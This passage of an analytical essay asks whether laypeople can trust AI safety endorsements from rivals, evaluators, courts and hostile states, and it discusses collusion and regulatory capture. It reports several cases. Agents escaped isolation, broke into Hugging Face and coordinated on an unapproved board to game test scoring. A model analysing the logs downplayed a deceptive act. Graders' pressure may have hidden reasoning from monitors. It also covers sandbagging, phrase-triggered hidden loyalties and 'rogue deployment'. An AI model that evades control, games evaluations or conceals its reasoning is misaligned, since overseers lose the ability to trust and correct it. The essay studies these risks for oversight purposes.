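Competition law is another obstacle. SBS reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that cooperation between leading companies might break antitrust rules. After he called for the industry to slow down together, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action on 20 September.

Rivals who cooperate in private are also less clearly opposed. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the work had gone on for several weeks but gave no details, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The work may be excellent, but a layperson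 still can't tell whether companies that cooperate this way would publish each other's flaws.

The companies do agree in public that AI may become dangerous. An Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that their leaders spoke out within hours of each other on 30 November. Amodei suggested mandatory audits and a government power to block new models, and OpenAI's founders wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Asking for rules on one's own products looks like a statement against interest, but David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford audits that small ones can't. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has made a similar complaint.

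They have a point about the audits. But a company that says it may lose control of its product also frightens customers and gives an argument to people who want to ban it. The companies' agreement is therefore fair evidence that their leaders are worried, but it gives a layperson very little evidence about whether any particular system is safe.

### Critics who read the safety case

Outside critics have come closer than rival companies to endorsing a claim of safety. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic assessed the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might act against the company's wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible.

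METR saw unpublished evidence from Anthropic and worked with the company through several rounds of revisions to the report. According to Anthropic, METR endorsed the report's assessment of the risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Anthropic did not accept every criticism, and it published the report before the two sides had settled their differences. The exercise also led Anthropic to rethink how a model might do harm and to change its training to make models' written reasoning easier to monitor.

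Reservations like these make an endorsement more informative, because a reviewer who endorsed a claim out of politeness would probably not have listed its weaknesses. METR thought the conclusion was right but did not find the whole case for it convincing. Anthropic also published a review by its own staff, which agreed with METR. That review is much weaker evidence for a layperson, because the reviewers work for the company whose claim they were checking.

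METR's endorsement covers only harm that the model might start by itself, not harm by people who misuse it. It applies to the models and safeguards of summer 2025. METR is also a critic rather than an opponent, since it would gain some reputation by exposing a bad argument but sells no product that competes with Claude.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that a mistake in training its models had probably done little harm. Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. During training, other AI systems grade the model's work. If the graders can see the reasoning, a model that loses marks for a worrying thought may learn to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let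 some graders see the reasoning of several models. Anthropic had made the same mistake with three of its models.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Seeing the model's reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and a score for how well that reasoning reveals the model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the mistake.

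Those measurements could still have missed very small effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of these and lost marks each time, that would be 15 in every million of all its attempts (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake), and the average grades would barely change. The model might still have learned to hide the goal. The reviewer guessed that there was about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

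Redwood could not check whether so little pressure would be enough, because that depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's staff also said they thought this scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They did respond to criticism, and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

According to the reviewer, people who assume that the missing information is reassuring will find the analysis very reasonable, while people who assume that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade will find it "absolutely not convincing". Agreement between opponents is supposed to help readers who distrust the developer, but Redwood's endorsement can't help them because part of it depends on trusting OpenAI.

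### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents it had meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

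OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August that agreed on the main facts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI also agreed that the break-in had happened and, after OpenAI investigated, that OpenAI's agents had done it.

OpenAI's admission is strong evidence for the same reason the Soviet confession about the Krasnoyarsk radar was. But OpenAI made it after the victim had gone public, when staying silent would have been risky, so it shows little about whether OpenAI would have reported a break-in that nobody else had noticed.

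The accounts differ mainly in what each party could see. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but the records of what the agents had written to each other belonged to OpenAI. METR and Redwood relied on the access OpenAI gave them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. It also concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test would score the agents, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have confirmed or refuted this from its own servers.

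METR openly describes the limits of its investigation. OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, though it invited them back twice to look at more data. They could not question the model mainly responsible for the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR analysed it with OpenAI's models, at OpenAI's expense. One of these models had played a small part in the incident. METR found that an analysis described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms, but it found no specific evidence that the model had done this on purpose.

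Other AI safety researchers and commentators thought these terms were too restrictive. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although the agents began misbehaving earlier and continued afterwards, and the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions. Critics also said that OpenAI could remove material from the report and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. One wanted the investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American air crash investigators have. METR has since agreed to work inside OpenAI as one of four embedded evaluators, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

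This objection weakens some parts of the report much more than others. A company with influence over a report might remove embarrassing findings, but it has no motive to add them. So a layperson can believe METR's description of hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack, much as he can believe a confession. But he can conclude almost nothing from the fact that the report doesn't discuss the weeks before and after. METR and Redwood also don't count as two independent verifiers, since they depended on the same company for access.

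### Opponents with legal powers

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, described the Hugging Face attack as only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. He blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. These are accusations by a party that wants to win, and the figure of 80 depends on what the state counts as an incident. A layperson should treat them like an American charge of Soviet cheating in the 1980s, and wait to see what evidence comes with them.

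A lawsuit could produce that evidence through discovery, where each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for records from the weeks that METR did not cover and for internal messages about the other incidents. OpenAI's lawyers could object, but a judge would decide whether the objection was valid, while an invited reviewer has no one to appeal to if the company refuses a request.

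Suppose an invited reviewer publishes every flaw it finds, but the developer shows it only half of the relevant records. Its endorsement is then no stronger evidence of safety than one from an equally skilled reviewer that sees everything but hides half of its findings. If the reviewer would catch nine flaws in ten with full access, the likelihood ratio of its endorsement drops from 10 to 1.8. The developer's control over access can therefore reduce the value of an endorsement more than any weakness in the reviewer's methods.

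Discovery also has limits. A judge may seal documents to protect commercial information, and the two sides may settle before the evidence comes out at trial. A settlement would not mean that they agreed about the facts, since either might accept one to save time and money. The case is also about past incidents, while the public mostly wants to know about future systems. The most useful outcome for a layperson would be for the state to see the records and then publicly withdraw some of its accusations, because it would be endorsing the company's claims against its own interest.

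In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The White House also pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, after four days, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that all five major American developers, including Anthropic, nevertheless agreed by May to let CAISI test their models before release.

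This could be a good source of agreement between opponents, because few people would accuse that administration of protecting Anthropic. But the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, announced only that it had completed more than 40 assessments, not what the testers found. Companies can also still refuse to take part.

### Which exercises met the premises?

The table gives rough judgements on the first three premises of the argument from opponents.

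| Exercise | Opposed interests? | Able to find a serious flaw? | Free to publish? | What they agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other | Partly, as commercial rivals | Only flaws visible from outside | Mostly | Particular flaws, and nothing egregious |
| METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report | Weakly | Fairly well, with unpublished evidence | Yes | Very low risk of one kind, in 2025 |
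| Redwood reviews OpenAI's grading mistake | Weakly | Partly, as the amount of training was secret | Yes | The mistake probably did little harm |
| METR and Redwood study the Hugging Face attack | Weakly | For one week, without the main model | Within OpenAI's terms | What went wrong |
| California sues OpenAI | Strongly | Potentially well | Mostly, unless a judge seals evidence | Nothing yet |

So far, the parties with the strongest reason to find flaws have had the poorest access, probably because developers share secrets more readily with people who will not use them against the developer. Those people have less reason to look for flaws, and their endorsement is least convincing to someone who distrusts the developer. Compulsory access could change this, because the developer would no longer choose who receives it.

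Most of the agreement so far has been about flaws, such as GPT-4.1's help with dangerous requests or the attack on Hugging Face. Laypeople can trust this kind of agreement fairly easily, because other experts can check a flaw and the developer responsible would rather deny it. The closest thing to an endorsement of safety is METR's acceptance that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low. In 2025, that gave laypeople some reason to believe the risk was very low, but it gives them little reason to trust the much more capable models Anthropic has released since.

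## Could hostile states vouch for each other's AI?

Few people would suspect the Chinese or American government of covering up for the other country's AI companies. If each government examined the other country's systems and accepted them as safe, laypeople would have better evidence than an invited reviewer can give them. Whether this could happen depends on what each government can check and what it would do with any flaw it found.

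### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, divides the checking into two parts, much as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors would check that each state's declarations are true, including what it says about how it trained a model and how the model scored on tests. They would also look for undeclared work, which could be done in the spare hours of a known data centre or on unreported chips.

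Checking a rival's AI is harder than counting its missiles, partly because software is easy to copy. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a crew cut up a missile and know that it was gone. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and inspectors who watch someone delete the file can't tell whether other copies exist. Most proposals therefore focus on AI chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that verifiable controls are easier to put on chips, which are physical objects, than on data or algorithms.

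The evidence is also secret. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. To learn that, inspectors would need the code, the data and the model, which the inspected state least wants a rival to have. New START inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how to build them, but AI inspectors don't yet have an equally convenient way to check a model without exposing its secrets. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

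Finally, one forbidden training run would disprove the claim that "no dangerous training took place", but no number of clean inspections could prove it. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof.

### Accounting for the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It describes how a state could support a claim that it has not done a forbidden run by accounting for its chip-hours. A data centre logs its work, inspectors confirm the log, and the state argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

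In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of them were used. A forbidden run that needs 20 million chip-hours would take more than five years using only the 300,000 unconfirmed hours each month. But if the state has 100 such data centres and can link them, it has 30 million unconfirmed chip-hours a month, which is more than enough. Better training methods might also cut the requirement from 20 million to 10 million without anyone telling the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart count distributed training and improving algorithms among the core difficulties, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

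To check the log, inspectors could rerun some of the declared work and see whether the results match. If 10 of a state's 1,000 declared blocks of work are false, inspectors who rerun 200 blocks at random have an 89% chance of picking at least one false block. As with the IAEA's canisters, the calculation covers only what is on the list. It also assumes that rerunning a false block exposes it, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved research problem.

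The rerunning has to happen where neither side can steal the other's code. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center", whose hardware both sides have checked and which would reveal only the verdict. They also propose installing verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the flow of data between small groups of perhaps 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, because the text it sends out contains little data, but it couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment, but not the code.

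### Six layers, and how long they would take

Baker and colleagues describe six layers for verifying compliance, each of which could in principle work without the others. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence work.

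The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that somebody does. With ten people, the chance is 18%. As AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, fewer people may need to know.

Six layers may also be less safe than they sound, because several could fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and some of the spying, and a compromised chip supplier might defeat several technical checks. If each layer has an even chance of catching a violation and the layers fail independently, a clean result is 64 times as likely when there is no violation as when there is one. A 10% chance that all six fail for a common reason cuts that ratio to about 9.

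The table compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | What is checked | Who checks | Possible now | Time for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are, whether known chips are doing a large training run, and whether test results are authentic | Foreign inspectors and devices that both states trust | Visits to data centres, counting chips, cameras | Under two years to design and test one kind of monitoring device, and years of research for most other methods |
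| Baker and colleagues | Declared and undeclared work on thousands of chips over several months | Devices vetted by both states, staff who talk, intelligence agencies | Whistleblowing, interviews, spying | No date, because it depends on solving a list of research problems |
| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement, including rules on what data centres compute | The states themselves, with special hardware and a shared data centre | Pooling resources, and some sharing of knowledge and chips | A few years for data-centre rules, given serious effort |

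In their estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort. Even with that effort, Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as only "limited." Without it, states would mostly rely on visits, informants and spies. Intelligence evidence helps laypeople least because it is harder for third parties to verify, as Baker and colleagues note.

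### Keeping a rule is different from being safe

A hostile state could accept that its rival had kept to a rule on computing power or training, or it could accept the different claim that the rival's system was safe. Most of this work concerns the first claim. Baker and colleagues warn that even if states can verify that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on computing power as a stand-in for a better goal, which they think the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough to discuss.

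Laypeople could mistake compliance with a computing limit for strong evidence of safety. Suppose 90% of safe systems would comply with the limit, and so would 60% of unsafe ones. Then even perfect proof that a rival had complied would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and would raise a layperson's confidence that the rival's system is safe from 50% to 60%. A newspaper headline such as "China confirms American AI within limits" would sound much more reassuring than that increase justifies.

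To endorse a system's safety, a state would have to test it. Scher and Thiergart identify several difficulties: making sure the tested model is the one in use, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Some chips already have a sealed area that runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden. This could help with the first two difficulties, although existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. The chips would not make the tests themselves work, and Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the open problems.

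A hostile state may also have a motive to hide the flaws it finds. If Chinese testers found a trick that made an American military AI misidentify its targets, Beijing would probably want to keep the trick for itself. A hostile state could therefore be very unlikely to report the flaws it is best at finding. Its endorsement would then be little better evidence of safety than the developer's own word, however good its testers are.

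A government does have a reason to publish a rival's rule violations, or flaws that threaten both countries, such as a system that might escape its developers' control, because doing so puts pressure on the rival. But a government that found a shared threat might warn its rival in private, leaving the public with no evidence.

### One AI that both sides inspect

Scher and Thiergart briefly suggest that an AI system trusted by both states could evaluate each state's models. It could read a state's secret code and report only whether the model passed, which would allow checks on complicated properties without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart say this would require favourable developments in AI technology.

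American and Chinese engineers might choose the training data together and watch the training in a data centre that both sides had searched. Each side would then try to catch the finished model favouring the other. If neither could, they would let the model examine their AI systems and agree in advance to act on its verdicts. A layperson would not need to understand any of this to see whether a government obeyed a verdict it disliked. Doing so would be an endorsement against the government's own interest.

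Engineers can read every number in a model and still not know how it will behave. A model with a hidden loyalty might give fair answers until a prompt contained a particular phrase. Each side could test the other's ability to detect such loyalties by planting them in practice copies of a model. If the Chinese team found 45 of 50 that the Americans had planted, its chance of detecting that kind of flaw would be about 90%. This would be more than anyone knows about most verifiers, but the estimate would not cover loyalties that neither team thought of planting, or unintended faults.

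A fault in a shared judge could also lead both governments to endorse the same wrong answer, whereas two separate judges might make different mistakes.

The idea is also close to circular, because people want the judge to tell them whether they can trust powerful AI systems, but they would first have to know that they can trust the judge. Scher and Thiergart consider a related proposal, to design AI systems that refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

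This circularity is easier to avoid if the judge does less. Engineers from both sides can read every line of an ordinary program that compares a training log with a rerun. The program could help both sides agree that a state had kept to a computing limit, but not that a system was safe.

### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed at a Beijing summit to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks in September. The two governments agreed at a Washington summit later that month to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

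They describe even this differently. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump said Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the American side called the talks due in November the first. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, counts the September talks as the first round and dates the next to 27 November.

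The American agenda includes some testing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods could improve each country's tests, but neither country would be testing the other's models. Two days after a further summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two countries still had no agreed procedure for checking anything. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

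After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

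A layperson should probably treat this as one government's description of a shared intention. It may still be useful, but it is not evidence of what either army's systems do. Even a written version would be very hard to check, because the records of a human who approves whatever the machine recommends look much the same as those of one who thinks about each recommendation.

The incident channel could produce better evidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. If a government admitted that its country's AI had attacked a rival's hospital, the admission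 would be believable because it would damage that government. But the message would go to the rival government and might never be made public, so laypeople could conclude very little from not hearing of any incidents.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The United States tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Because those controls are meant to slow China down, Washington will have trouble persuading Beijing to let American inspectors count chips.

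### What the scientists have signed

Scientists have gone further than their governments, because they can sign as individuals. In March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers signed a set of "red lines". They agreed, among other things, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At a later meeting in Venice, the group called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states.

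The Beijing statement asked governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, but gave no numbers. It also did not say which existing systems were near a red line or who would inspect them. These omissions probably made the statement easier to sign, since a specific threshold would have affected some companies more than others, and naming a system would have meant accusing a signatory's country.

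In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. But China was not part of a separate agreement at the same meeting on governments testing new models with the companies that make them. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 had an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, including China, but it made no policy recommendations and recorded where its experts disagreed.

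The scientists' agreement is decent evidence that the dangers are not an invention of one country's companies or government. It is weaker evidence than agreement between the governments would be, because the people who attend such meetings mostly worry about AI already and have little to gain by proving their foreign colleagues wrong. None of the scientists has vouched for a particular system, so the statements they have signed don't tell a layperson whether the AI on his phone, or in a foreign army, is safe.

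## How do collusion and capture defeat the argument?

Collusion and capture both lower r, the chance that a verifier publishes a serious flaw it has found. This is hard for outsiders to spot because the verifier's researchers may still be excellent at finding flaws.

Endorsements from several verifiers are weaker evidence if the same thing would silence all of them. Suppose each verifier would find 90% of serious flaws but has only a 50% chance of publishing what it finds. If their reasons for silence are unrelated, endorsements from two verifiers have a combined likelihood ratio of 3.3, and endorsements from four have a ratio of 10.9. If the same thing would silence all of them, the ratio is about 2 for either two or four verifiers. A pact between rivals has this effect, and so can a single developer that sets the terms for every outsider it gives access to.

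### When silence pays

Rivals can collude without ever discussing it, as long as each expects to lose more by speaking than by keeping quiet. Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in its main rival's system. Publishing would win it customers worth 10 this year, but the rival would retaliate by publishing what it knew, which would cost the laboratory 2 in every later year. If the laboratory values next year's money at 90% of this year's, the later losses are worth 18 today and it stays silent. If it values next year's money at 80%, they are worth 8 and it publishes.

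Silence therefore holds best between parties that expect to deal with each other for years and can retaliate. A firm about to leave the business has much less to fear. Silence is also more likely when publishing a flaw would hurt the publisher too. If the news made customers nervous about every laboratory's products, and this reduced the publisher's gain by 3, to 7, the publisher would stay silent in both cases. Silence is easier to maintain among a few parties because any one of them can break it. If each party that knows of a flaw independently keeps quiet 80% of the time, two parties both keep quiet 64% of the time, and ten all keep quiet only 11% of the time.

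The German carmakers met all these conditions. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a car can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into its exhaust. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had discussed this system at regular technical meetings. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and each let the others know that it would not clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they all had the technology.

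In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. During the five years of the agreement, the companies openly competed for sales, and a buyer might reasonably have assumed that they were also competing to make exhausts cleaner.

Volkswagen also fitted illegal software that reduced emissions during official tests. The Commission did not find that the companies had coordinated on this, but no rival exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road for a non-profit group. Rival carmakers could have bought the same cars and run similar tests. Perhaps none thought of it, or none wanted anyone to start testing diesels on the road.

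### Supervisors who can be bought

Economists have studied how to stop a supervisor from colluding with the person he supervises. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) considers an owner who cannot watch a worker and hires a supervisor to do it. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the worker, which he can hide but not forge. If the worker would benefit from this, he can offer the supervisor a favour for hiding it. The owner can prevent this by making the reward for reporting at least as large as what the worker would pay for silence, but the owner bears the cost of that reward.

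Nobody pays AI evaluators on this scale. If a serious flaw would delay a release and cost the developer $1 billion, the developer would in principle pay up to $1 billion to keep it quiet, while an evaluator who publishes it gets some press coverage. Nobody has shown that a developer has offered an evaluator a bribe, and most evaluators would surely refuse one. But a developer can also offer early access to its next model, and it doesn't have to say that it could withdraw that access.

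*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, 1993) adds a second auditor to this kind of model. The inside auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while the outside auditor is honest but expensive. The owner can rely mainly on the inside auditor and occasionally use the outside one to deter collusion. Suppose an auditor gains 10 by hiding a flaw and loses 90 if a second auditor finds out. Rechecking slightly more than one review in ten is then enough to make hiding flaws a loss on average. For AI, the second auditor would need access as good as the first one's, so a developer that controls all access can also prevent the recheck.

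Governments can be captured too. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each have a lot at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow the details. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new long-distance carrier to start since its creation in 1938. Stigler's claim is too sweeping, since the European Commission did fine the carmakers. But a layperson who reads that a regulator has approved an AI system should ask who wanted that regulator created and who wrote its rules.

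### Three rivals with the same customers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on three competing agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to rate how likely bonds were to be repaid, but the bonds' issuers paid for the ratings. According to the official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Its revenue from complex securities of this kind rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of its total revenue. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

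The agencies' models were also poor, so these figures don't show how much the payments contributed. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's was already charging issuers and Standard & Poor's was still charging investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it began charging issuers in 1974. Its ratings then rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring larger fees.

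An issuer could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, which weakened the ratings even if each agency was fairly honest. Suppose each agency independently spots nine bad bonds in ten and approves every good one. If investors see a rating from one agency chosen in advance, a top rating has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the issuer can try three agencies and publish the best result, a bad bond gets at least one top rating 27% of the time, and the ratio drops to 3.7. Competition made this worse, because an agency that refused a top rating could lose the fee to a rival.

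### Critics who work for the other side

A party can also create its own critic. Between 1921 and 1926 the Soviet secret police ran a fake underground monarchist movement, the Trust, which persuaded émigrés and foreign intelligence services that it was a real opposition. Some governments run a milder version through government-organised non-governmental organisations, or GONGOs. *What Is a GONGO?* (Naím, 2007) lists several, including the Myanmar Women's Affairs Federation and the Sudanese Human Rights Organization.

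A captured group can criticise its sponsor regularly and still be worthless as a verifier. If it complains about ten small faults a year but would never publish a serious one, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Its small complaints help the sponsor by making the group look independent.

A developer could fund a real group that cares mainly about, say, copyright or children's use of chatbots, and present that group's approval as approval from an opponent. A group's funding is a much better warning sign than its tone, but it doesn't prove collusion, since a group may take money from a company and still criticise it.

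### What AI developers have in common

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems. They expect to compete for years and could retaliate against each other by publishing flaws. They would also all lose if the public came to fear AI or lawmakers imposed strict rules. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that listed voluntary safety measures and signalled that the government would not regulate for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

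The companies do not want exactly the same rules. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a dispute over a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would have replaced much state law with federal rules that were stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin, a critic, listed the bill among reasons to doubt that Anthropic was really different from its competitors. Dario Amodei replied with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and its delay in releasing one of its models. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, accepts that these choices were sacrifices.

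There is no public evidence that AI developers have agreed to hide each other's flaws. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each published unfavourable findings about both companies' models. But those findings mostly concerned behaviour that any paying customer could have found, so neither company lost much by publishing them. A better test of their honesty would be whether they disclosed a flaw that only they knew about.

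### What evaluators depend on

Evaluators depend on developers mainly for access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Too little time lowers d because hurried testers miss more. Dependence on access also affects r, since an evaluator that objects publicly may get less time, or none, with the next model.

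The evaluator best known to the public is probably METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products and its work with their unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its offices are in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

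There are also personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, thinks such overlaps are nearly unavoidable, because people with the necessary expertise will usually have crossed paths with the people they evaluate. This is a fair defence of the individuals, but a layperson still has no way to tell which friendships would make somebody soften a report.

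Other evaluators have ordinary commercial ties to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from the inside, but Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to sell the company's AI tools to businesses. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest in 2006, when the banks whose securities they rated also paid them.

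Evaluators have a reason to resist capture because they have reputations to protect. METR would be worth little to Anthropic or OpenAI if nobody believed it. Credit rating agencies made the same argument, but concern for their reputations did not keep their ratings reliable. The argument may work better for METR because it earns no fee for a favourable verdict, whereas Moody's was paid for each bond it rated.

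### Who decides what the public reads

The contracts between developers and evaluators show these pressures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements that had required their approval.

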